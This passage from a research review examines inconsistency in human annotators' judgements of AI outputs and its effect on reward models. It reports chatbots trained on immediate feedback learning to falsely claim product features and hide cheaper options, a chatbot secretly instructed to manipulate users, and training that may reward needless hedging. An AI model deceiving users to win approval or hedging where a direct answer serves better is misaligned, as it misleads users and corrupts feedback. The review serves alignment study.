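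Choice by reasons also predicts that annotators will be inconsistent more often when A is better for different reasons on the two versions than when it is better for the same reason on both, such as being faster. Researchers could test this by comparing pairs in which A's overall advantage is about the same.

If contingent thinking is the main difficulty, asking annotators to choose for each version just before the final choice should help more than a list. A similar change roughly halved the errors in most of Esponda and Vespa's problems, so some inconsistency would probably remain. Judging the known cases earlier in the session should help less, as it did in the vote. The company experiment suggests another test, in which researchers tell annotators that the script they pick will go to two shops, one with each version. The scripts would be the same, but both versions would now be real,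 and more annotators should pick A.

Asking annotators to guess the version before they choose could help distinguish the mathematical models. In the simple quantum-like model, guessing ends the superposition and removes the interference term, so the share picking A should lie between the shares in the two conditions where the version is known. Nasu and Maruyama's model does not predict that a guess will change anything. It predicts that annotators who are confident about the version will mostly pick A and unsure annotators will pick B more often. Researchers could check this by asking for a probability instead of a guess.

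Even if annotators returned to A after guessing, that would not prove the quantum-like model right, because guessing "older version" may simply lead an annotator to picture the script stopping halfway, with half the records in each table.

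## How judgements of AI answers change on repetition and with added context

No published experiment seems to have used the three-condition test with people comparing AI outputs. The nearest studies ask people to judge the same AI answers more than once, or tell them more about the user before they compare answers. Repeated judgements help show how many errors a test must allow for. Comparisons with added context show what people prefer in some of the known cases, but not whether they choose consistently when the context is unknown.

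### The closest experiments

Two studies have tested language models with questions about the sure-thing principle, but neither shows how people judge AI outputs. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) has models simulate people in a prisoner's dilemma, with the other player's move either known or unknown. In *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023), researchers told ChatGPT which of two bets they preferred and asked it to infer their preference between two others. Its first answer violated the principle, and its second was ambiguous.

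*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines people's preferences when they do not know how capable an AI agent will be after training. In its example, a labeler compares two paths. The shorter one is better if the trained agent will follow it perfectly, but the longer one is better if the agent is likely to go wrong. A human study confirmed that beliefs about the agent's capabilities affect preferences, but preferring different paths for different agents is consistent with the sure-thing principle. The principle might not apply even if labelers preferred the same path at every known capability level and switched when they did not know the level, because the agent's capability depends partly on their feedback.

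In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how 121 people's preferences among three AI advisors changed with the intended use. Participants read each advisor's replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured but didn't argue from those values, another argued from those values but recommended the opposite decision, and a third argued from those values and recommended the decision they favoured. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants picked the advisor that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. When they considered using the advisors for new tasks, their preference shifted by 12.9 percentage points from that advisor towards the one that matched both their reasons and their decision. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% for a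 consultation to 38% for letting the advisor act on their behalf.

This design could become a test if participants were also asked to choose an advisor knowing only that it would either draft a message for their review or act for them. The researchers would assign the role independently of the participants' choice.

### Making the same comparison twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct estimate of how often people change their minds about AI answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had already asked ChatGPT. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with access to the person's details and recent experiences, and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

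The table shows how often annotators preferred the same answer, and the error rate that would produce this result if errors were independent. It also shows the share of consistent annotators who, at that error rate, would answer A, A and B in one round of the three-condition test.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Implied error rate | Consistent annotators answering AAB |
|---|---|---|---|
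| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 15% | 11% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 29% | 15% |
| All comparisons | 51 of 75 (68%) | 20% | 13% |

The participants knew their own circumstances, so doubt about who was asking cannot explain the changes. Some changes may have been small, because answering "about the same" the second time counted as a change. With sampling error alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%, and the true range is wider because only ten people made the comparisons.

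Slight preferences create a problem for the protocol proposed earlier, which needs pairs in which one output is only modestly better. If annotators err on 29% of answers, the majority rule over five rounds would misclassify 11% of consistent annotators as inconsistent. The four-of-five rule would misclassify fewer than 1% of them, but it would identify only about 17% of inconsistent annotators, compared with 58% at an error rate of 15%. A study of close comparisons would therefore need more rounds or many more annotators.

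Other tasks appear to produce more consistent answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in the opposite order, every rating was within one point of the first. On a preference scale, though, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie, so this result does not show that people would repeat their preferences as reliably. Three people who evaluated AI-generated images for *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gave the same answer to eight of nine repeated questions, but nine questions are too few to estimate an error rate.

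### Scores that change with time and wording

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored answers from language models. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to fulfil requests. The researchers called a person's scores for two similar items inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

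By this criterion, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Neither figure is an error rate. In PRISM, 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contain different answers to the same prompt, which people may reasonably score differently.

Forty-four of the PRISM pairs do match exactly, with the same prompt, answer and model. The two scores in each pair differ by 35 points on average. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed four others to confusion about the task and one to an unsettled view. But they selected all 44 pairs because the scores differed, so these cases don't show how often people contradict themselves.

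Scores can also vary more than choices. An annotator who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still pick the same answer from a pair.

The PluriHarms data include three pairs of differently worded requests that one of the researchers judged to be essentially the same. Across these pairs, 17% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
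|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The app and reactor requests had similar shares of large score differences, but probably for different reasons. For the app, people's scores moved in both directions and the average hardly changed, as it would with random error. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so the second wording made the request seem less harmful. Averaging repeated answers would not remove this effect.

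A wording effect could look like a breach of the sure-thing principle. The three conditions in the database test differ by one sentence, and annotators might favour Script B in the unknown version simply because that version's sentence sounds more cautious. Researchers could write several versions of each sentence and check whether the result depends on which one annotators see.

In their most quoted result, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's harm scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much random sets of the same person's scores varied. To produce the majority labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a vote, with a score of 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless.

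This result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it does not show that the excluded annotators had unstable preferences. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will also give varied scores. The annotators with more varied scores rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them would flip the labels of borderline requests even if their opinions were stable. Keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the labels of 17 requests, while keeping only the more inconsistent half changed 11.

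Developers could not easily screen out these annotators in advance. Demographic details, political views and psychological traits explained little of the variation between them.

### Choices swapped without warning

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone else changes their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a dataset published by Anthropic. After half of their choices, they explained their decision on a page that showed only one answer. On four trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

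Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants pointed out none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

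Participants who missed a swap had not always forgotten their original choice. Language models classified the written explanations, and Wu reports that the classifications were checked by hand. Participants drew on the displayed answer in 42 explanations and on the answer they had originally chosen in 69. Another 71 explanations were too vague to trace to either. Some participants who had not objected to the swaps at the time described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

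Participants did not report 91% of the swaps, but this figure is not an error rate for the three-condition test. They made their choices before the swap, and nobody asked them to choose again. Someone whose preferences never change could miss every swap by trusting what the page showed. The page also made swaps hard to notice because it did not show the two answers side by side.

However, the experiment casts doubt on two ways of telling an error from a preference. An annotator who clicks Script B by mistake may not notice when asked to confirm the choice, and may write a convincing defence of B when asked to explain it. Researchers would learn more by hiding the earlier answer and repeating the comparison. They should still leave time between rounds, because the 69 explanations based on the original choice suggest that people partly remember what they picked.

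Researchers planning a study can reasonably assume an error rate of 20%, based on the repeated comparisons. They would still need to estimate the rate in the study itself, because neither the swapped choices nor the changing scores establish it, and the greeting and reactor examples suggest that it depends heavily on what people are judging.

### Adding context to a request

The better answer to "Is coffee good for you?" may depend on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined how such missing facts affect comparisons of AI answers in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They took 3,580 requests from five collections used to evaluate language models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the requests needed more context.

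The models then wrote follow-up questions for each request, each with a set of possible answers. For the coffee request, one question was whether the user had hypertension. The researchers had a model pick one answer to each question to create a single invented user for each request. They collected judgements in three settings.

| Setting | Model sees the context when answering | Evaluator sees the context |
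|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Implicit context discovery | No | Yes |
| Adaptive evaluation | Yes | Yes |

Human evaluators compared answers from three pairs of models. For each pair and setting, three people judged each of 100 examples, giving 2,700 judgements in all. Every evaluator saw one request in one setting.

Context generally increased agreement, by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 3 to 10 among language models acting as evaluators. With context, evaluators also based fewer of their judgements on surface features such as style. For some pairs of models, adding context changed which model won more comparisons.

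The middle setting is the most relevant to the sure-thing principle because the answers stay the same and only the evaluator's information changes. In adaptive evaluation, the models write new answers for the invented user, so a reversal may reflect how well each model used the context. Agreement is also hard to compare across settings because evaluators who saw the context first had to check whether each answer met every stated requirement. That checklist could have brought their judgements closer together even if the context itself had little effect.

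Evaluators who see only the coffee request may imagine different users and reasonably prefer different answers, so greater agreement with context doesn't mean that anyone was inconsistent without it. Reversing a ranking when context is added isn't inconsistent either, because a healthy user and one with high blood pressure may need different answers.

### What the comparisons with context lack

To find a breach, researchers would need the same evaluator to compare the same two answers to the coffee question for a user with hypertension, a user without it, and a user who might have it. In the 2024 study, different people judged the requests with and without context, and each request had only one invented user. The standard setting also did not mention hypertension, so evaluators may have assumed that the user was healthy. Their choices would then reflect that assumption rather than uncertainty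 about whether the user had hypertension.

The known cases must also cover every possibility. When Malaviya and colleagues asked people to check sets of follow-up answers, majorities rated only about 75% of them as complete. A gap can make a consistent evaluator look inconsistent. For a request about baking a pumpkin pie, the listed dietary needs were none, gluten-free, dairy-free, vegan and low-sugar. Suppose recipe A has an almond crust and an evaluator prefers it in all five cases. The evaluator might still prefer recipe B for an unknown user, who could be allergic to nuts. This would not violate the principle, because the evaluator might also prefer B if told about the allergy.

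Annotators cannot practically judge answers for every possible user, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A request for a Swiss travel plan came with three possible budgets, four types of activity and four kinds of travelling party, which makes 48 possible users. Requests had about nine follow-up questions on average, and nine questions with only two answers each would produce 512 possible users.

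Using separate groups does not solve this, because the disjunction law becomes weaker as the number of cases grows. If 95% of people prefer A in every known case, the minimum share who prefer A when the case is unknown falls from 90% with two cases to 50% with ten and zero with 20. A practical test would therefore vary one question with two answers, such as whether the user has hypertension, and keep all other facts about the user fixed.

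A later benchmark, *PairPref* (2026), offers better materials for such a test. It pairs situations to test when an AI system should apply a preference that a user has expressed before. Two annotators checked whether 200 of its revised pairs were properly controlled, and one accepted all 200 while the other accepted 199. Researchers can evidently change one relevant fact in a request while keeping the rest comparable. To test the sure-thing principle, they would add a third version that leaves that fact open and ask people to compare the same two replies in each version.

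Real users' preferences are a useful check on judgements made for invented users, because someone judging for an invented user might give more credit for matching every stated detail than a real user would. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the model had ordinary instructions to use personal information where appropriate, real users preferred the answer written with that information in 39% of comparisons and the one written without it in 42%.

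People who judge answers to their own questions already know most of the facts that a stranger would have to guess. They could take part in a test of how added context changes judgements only if the missing fact were one they did not know either, such as whether a strike will disrupt their trip. If the missing fact were about the user, someone else would have to judge the answers.

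## Judgements made before and after the outcome is seen

Annotators can judge an answer when they read it (foresight feedback) or after they have seen its consequences (hindsight feedback). The two judgements often differ, which may reflect what the annotator learned in between rather than inconsistency.

### Foresight and hindsight value

In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton compare the two kinds of feedback for chatbots that advise customers. In one example, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't specify the resolution. The chatbot can see the listings, but the customer can't.

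The researchers score buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price the customer paid. The scores for options B and C depend on whether B has 8K.

| | Option B has 8K | Option B lacks 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Customer buys B | 1 | −1 |
| Customer buys C | 0.70 | 1 |

The foresight value of an output is the utility that the evaluator expects after reading it. In simplified notation,

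$$V_{\text{foresight}}(o) = \sum_s b(s \mid o)\,U(s, o)$$

Here $o$ is the output, $s$ is a possible state, and $U(s,o)$ is the utility the user ends up with in that state after acting on the output. The evaluator's belief $b(s \mid o)$ is the probability they give to $s$ once they have read the output. Hindsight value replaces this belief with a probability that the output cannot influence:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(o) = \sum_s w(s)\,U(s, o)$$

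The probability $w(s)$ comes from a world model, a program that simulates what happens next. The researchers can keep this probability independent of the AI's output by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The output can then still affect what the customer buys, but not the prediction of how that purchase turns out.

Suppose 20% of televisions like Option B have 8K. If a chatbot says so and recommends C, its advice has both a foresight and a hindsight value of 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94. If another chatbot falsely states that B has 8K and the customer believes it completely, its advice has a foresight value of 1 but a hindsight value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. An evaluator who judges the advice immediately will slightly prefer the lie, so training on such judgements will encourage lying.

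### Training on simulated outcomes

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. A listing could describe a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified.

The researchers used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of people. It played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and chose which shop's service was more satisfactory. In one version, it compared the services immediately after the conversations. In another, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. In the third, called oracle hindsight, it was shown the full set of information. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for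 training in each setting, plus 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on 1,200 further examples.

They trained the chatbots with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

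| Training | Average satisfaction | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell, ending at −0.71. Only buying a product without a needed feature scores below zero, so at least 71% of simulated customers did this. Satisfaction and utility also diverged for restaurant and course advice, where simulated outcomes again raised utility.

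The gain is large, but a utility of 0.18 is still low, since a customer who never bought anything would score 0. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight can also still mislead customers. In one conversation, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the customer needed, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot presented the $950 one as the only dishwasher with them. The customer bought it and learned that it had adjustable racks, so the feedback did not reveal that the chatbot had left out the cheaper one.

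PPO training still reached a utility of 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so a stronger model wasn't necessary. Training on shopping conversations with simulated outcomes also seemed to make Llama-3-8B more truthful outside shopping. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up claims was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes, and 0.43 after training with immediate feedback.

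*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) applies a similar idea to effects on society. A language model projects the long-run consequences of a system's advice, and the developers use these projections to retrain the system. The paper reports a substantial improvement, but describes the method as a proof of concept.

### How people rated the chatbots

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each one a shopping task from a set of ten. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

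| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated both chatbots almost the same before seeing the outcome, although one served them much worse. After they saw the outcome, their ratings of the two chatbots differed by about one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, ratings given before the outcome was seen had no significant correlation with utility.

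This is the best evidence in *RLHS* that hindsight matters to real people, but people only tested the finished chatbots, and the judgements used for training came from a model. To check that model, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The model's choice matched the majority's in all ten cases, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten cases, a model that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time. A majority vote also hides how much individuals disagreed.

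### Misinformed or inconsistent

The rating could drop from 3.74 to 2.65 even if everyone judged consistently. Suppose shoppers give a 5 to advice that gets them the right product and a 1 to advice that doesn't. If they are 70% sure the product is right, they should rate the advice 3.8 beforehand. If only 40% of the products turn out to be right, the average rating afterwards will be 2.6. These shoppers rated the advice sensibly both times, but the chatbot had made them too optimistic.

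If people's expectations had been accurate, the average rating would not have changed, even though individual ratings would have. The ratings for the chatbot trained with partial hindsight, 3.69 and 3.71, fit this pattern. A drop in the average therefore measures how misinformed people were, as long as each rating reflects an average over the outcomes they expect.

The same problem arises with choices. Suppose two annotators pick Script B to move the shop's customer records. One believes B's comment, "works on all versions", and thinks the shop probably runs the older version. The other knows exactly what each script does but is inconsistent. Both then watch the scripts run on the older version.

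| Annotator | Told newer version | Told older version | Version unknown | After watching the scripts run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | A | B | B | A |
| Inconsistent | A | A | B | A |

If researchers ask annotators only before and after they see the outcome, they record the last two columns, which are identical. The misinformed annotator obeyed the sure-thing principle throughout, because their choice depended on the version and they changed it only when they learned that B's comment was false.

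Even for annotators who know what each script does, the comparison cannot show a violation, because it leaves out their choice for the state that didn't occur. In a comparison of groups, any share in the unknown case is consistent with the disjunction law if one of the two known shares is missing.

Researchers could tell the two annotators apart by showing each one both scripts running on both versions, then later asking again about a shop whose version is unknown. The misinformed annotator should now pick A, while the inconsistent one may still pick B. Researchers should keep their own record of the original choices, because people often don't notice when someone swaps their choice for another.

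A user may get a bad result without having held a false belief. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a user who updates her beliefs correctly after reading AI advice and then decides how much effort to spend on further checking. The advice can make checking not worth the effort, even though checking would have led to a better decision. Her decisions then get worse on average, but she is acting rationally given the effort she saves.

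### Evidence that information changes preferences

*RLHS* attributes the gap to beliefs, and beliefs alone can change what people prefer. The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* tested this with a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, another first watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video.

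All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but in one the car drove faster, in a way that could have bad consequences if it made a mistake. The researchers told participants that their preferences would be used to improve the car, so that they would think about how it might drive in future.

People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, an effect size the researchers call small. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would have the stronger preference for cautious driving about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

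The result depends on a heavily filtered sample. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 in each group. They also used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Still, everyone chose between the same kinds of clips, so the difference probably came from what people believed about the car.

More accurate beliefs did not always lead to better training. In a separate simulation, an agent learned to cross a small grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's actions were random, it did better if the simulated labelers knew this than if they assumed none were (average returns of −7.4 and −8.5). But when only 10% were random, it did better under the false assumption (3.1 compared with 1.5).

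*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect of information in a study of AI advice. In the study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful goal. About half saw warnings during the conversation that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics. Everyone rated the advice from 1 to 7, learned about the hidden goal, and rated the advice again.

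| Rating of the advice | Not warned, before and after | Warned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91, then 3.93 | 3.76, then 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30, then 5.28 | 5.55, then 5.85 |
| Would act on it | 4.24, then 3.63 | 3.23, then 2.81 |

Participants rated the same advice both times. Between the ratings, they learned only why the chatbot gave it, not what would happen if they followed it. Lowering the accuracy rating is reasonable, because advice from a manipulative source is less likely to be true. People who had seen the warnings already knew part of this, and their ratings of accuracy and bias changed less. For willingness to act on the advice, the difference between the groups was not significant.

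Annoyance at having been deceived may explain some of the change. Every participant learned of a harmful goal, so the study can't show how people would have reacted to a harmless one. A three-condition test would also need to include a harmless goal.

### When hindsight rewards luck

Hindsight feedback corrects false beliefs, but it can also reward luck. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

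Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 points higher on average. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Even so, they rated the successful decision higher in 44% of pairs and the failed one higher in only 9%.

This is outcome bias, in which the result changes how people judge the quality of a decision. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes it from hindsight bias, in which people who know the result overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out hindsight bias by telling the students the probabilities.

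Later studies confirm the effect for medical decisions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the original. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide confidence interval (0.21 to 1.08).

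*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset covering more than 2,000 people, contains a more striking version, in which the successful operation carried an 8% risk of death and the fatal one carried a 2% risk. People rated the decision to operate lower when the patient died (0.88 compared with 1.66), even though the doctor had better grounds for operating in that case. They did so again in a later wave of the survey.

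The evidence is weaker for moral judgements. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a preregistered attempt to reproduce the finding that chance outcomes affect people's ratings of how ethical a decision was. The main analysis did not confirm the finding.

It can be reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be evidence that the decision-maker ignored information that only they had, so they gave the students all the information the doctor had. In the shopping study, by contrast, the chatbot had the product listings and the customers didn't, so a television without 8K was good evidence of bad advice. Customers who lowered their ratings were mostly not punishing bad luck.

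Outcome bias is a bigger problem when nobody could have known the result. For example, one travel plan might be better unless there is a strike, which has only a 10% chance of happening. An annotator who sees a simulated future with a strike may mark that plan down, even though it was the right choice.

Asking for feedback before the outcome is seen does not necessarily stop outcomes from influencing it. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Raising a chance from 10% to 20% adds as much expected value as raising it from 80% to 90%, but success is still unlikely in the first case. They suggest that people judge their effort by the outcome they expect.

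Judgements can also change because people view the options differently. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues examine an earlier argument that people usually compare options side by side when they choose, but later experience only one. An annotator comparing two answers might give weight to a small difference that a user who receives only one would never notice. This too could make judgements differ before and after the outcome is seen, without violating the sure-thing principle.

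### Averaging over simulated outcomes

Developers could reduce the effect of luck by averaging over many simulated outcomes. *RLHS* defines hindsight value as such an average, and its training method repeatedly samples states of the world. In Baron and Hershey's heart case, if 8% of simulated patients died, the students' ratings would average 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × (−0.05) = 0.78. A riskier operation would correctly average lower because more patients would die. The simulated outcomes must occur at realistic rates, though. If half of the simulated patients died, the same operation would average 0.40.

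Averaging works less well when each annotator sees one outcome and picks the better output. Suppose 60% of televisions like Option B have 8K, and annotators compare advice to buy B with advice to buy C. On the researchers' scale, buying B has an average utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and buying C has 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, so C is the better recommendation. But an annotator who sees an outcome in which B has 8K will pick the advice to buy B, and this happens 60% of the time.

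Adding annotators doesn't help, because it only brings the share who pick B closer to 60%. A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula would score the advice to buy B about 0.4 points higher than the advice to buy C. Each pick records which purchase turned out better but not by how much, so the large loss when B lacks 8K counts no more than the small saving when B has it. If annotators instead rated each outcome in proportion to its utility, the average ratings would favour C, even if each annotator saw only one outcome.

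Another option is to show each annotator several simulated outcomes, or just the expected result, before they pick. The simulations may still miss a rare outcome. If the risk of failure is 8%, a set of ten simulations has a 43% chance of including no failures, and a set of 50 has a less than 2% chance. Annotators would also have to weigh the outcomes correctly, and the experiments on outcome bias did not test whether people can do this.

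The theoretical guarantee in *RLHS* does not settle the matter, because it concerns how far ahead evaluators can see, not how many possible futures they see. If evaluators see $N$ steps ahead, the resulting error in the difference between two outputs' values is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result also assumes that evaluators choose according to a formula like Bradley-Terry, with fixed underlying values, so it does not cover inconsistent evaluators.

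One simulated outcome is enough to show which output is better when that output is better in every state, as with the two database scripts, provided the simulation runs both scripts on the same version. If it draws a version separately for each script and the two versions are equally likely, then a quarter of the time A will run on the older version (worth 4) and B on the newer one (worth 7). An annotator who sees only those results will reasonably pick B, although A is better on both versions.

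## What a reward model learns from inconsistent comparisons

Developers mostly train on choices that annotators made without knowing the state. If the same annotators would have chosen differently had they known the state, whatever it was, the reward model learns the preference they expressed under uncertainty, and training amplifies it.

### From a pick to a trained model

Suppose annotators compare the two scripts for moving the shop's customer records, and Script A is better on both versions of the database software. 90% of them pick A when the request states the version, but only 30% do when it doesn't. By the disjunction law, at least half of them must be answering inconsistently.

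The Bradley-Terry fit turns each share into a difference in scores. The values in the last column of the table come from the idealised training step that Halpern and colleagues analyse, with $\beta = 5$, under the assumption that the model wrote both scripts equally often before training.

| Request | Annotators picking A | A's score minus B's | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the newer version | 90% | +2.20 | Over 99.9% |
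| States the older version | 90% | +2.20 | Over 99.9% |
| Leaves the version out | 30% | −0.85 | 1.4% |

With the utilities used earlier and equally likely versions, the average value of the model's answers to the third request falls from 5.25 before training to about 3.55 after.

A developer would probably not notice. The reward model takes the text of the request as input, so it can fit all three rows without conflict. Checking the model against more picks would not help either. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, count how often a reward model gives the higher score to the output that annotators chose. A reward model that scores B higher for the third request would do well on that check.

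Inconsistency does much less damage when only a few annotators are inconsistent and the rest agree on A. Suppose 20% favour B only when the version is unknown, the rest always favour A, and everyone errs on 15% of answers. Then 71% still pick A when the version is unknown. A's lead falls from 1.73 points to 0.90, but the trained model still writes A about 99% of the time. If everyone else always favours A, the scores reverse only when more than half of the annotators are inconsistent. A minority can reverse them when some of the others favour B for at least one version. In Tversky and Shafir's gamble, only 30 of the 98 students answered inconsistently, yet most accepted after a win, most accepted after a loss, and most declined when the result was unknown.

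The effect could spread to other requests, though. A reward model has to score outputs that no annotator has compared, so it relies on features those outputs share with outputs in the training data. If annotators tend to pick scripts with progress messages when they lack a fact about the user, the reward model may score progress messages highly even when the request states that fact. This is an inference from how reward models work, not an experimental result.

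### Hedged answers as a possible case

Such inconsistency may matter when an answer is hedged. Suppose a user asks whether a command will work on the shop's database, which could be either of two versions, and the command works on both. Answer A is a plain yes. Answer B is a warning that it may depend on the version, with advice to check the manual. An annotator who knows that the command works on both versions would presumably prefer A whichever version the request named. If the request doesn't name the version, the same annotator might pick B because the warning seems careful.

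Training on such picks would teach a model to hedge where a direct answer would serve every user better. In the holiday problem, some people may similarly have paid $5 to postpone a purchase they would have made after either exam result. But no experiment seems to have tested whether annotators make the same kind of choice when comparing AI answers.

An annotator can prefer hedged answers and still be consistent. If the command fails on the older version, a plain yes might be worth 10 to a user with the newer version and −10 to a user with the older one, while a hedge is worth 6 to both. Picking the hedge is then right unless the chance that the user has the newer version is above 80%. An annotator who doesn't know whether the command works on both versions also has a good reason to prefer the hedge. To tell whether an annotator's preference for hedges is inconsistent, researchers would need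 that annotator's picks for each version, made with the same knowledge of the command.

### When a group reverses but its members are consistent

A fitted score can also change sign when every annotator obeys the sure-thing principle. The table shows an example with three equally large groups of annotators and two equally likely states. The first three rows give the utility of output A minus that of output B for each group.

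| | State 1 | State 2 | State unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Group 2 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Group 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Share preferring A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A's fitted score minus B's | +0.69 | +0.69 | −0.69 |

Groups 1 and 2 choose B when the state is unknown because they have more to lose from A than to gain. Only Group 3 prefers A in both states, and it still prefers A when the state is unknown. The share choosing A when the state is unknown is therefore one third, the lowest that the disjunction law allows.

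The reversal is correct if utilities are comparable between people, because B then has the higher total expected utility (the three differences in the last column add up to −1). B also has the higher total in each known state, where the differences are +1, +1 and −3. The labels from the known states therefore mislead the reward model, because two mild preferences for A outnumber one strong preference for B. When the state is unknown, each person in Groups 1 and 2 weighs a possible large loss against a smaller gain, so the strength of their preferences affects which output they pick.

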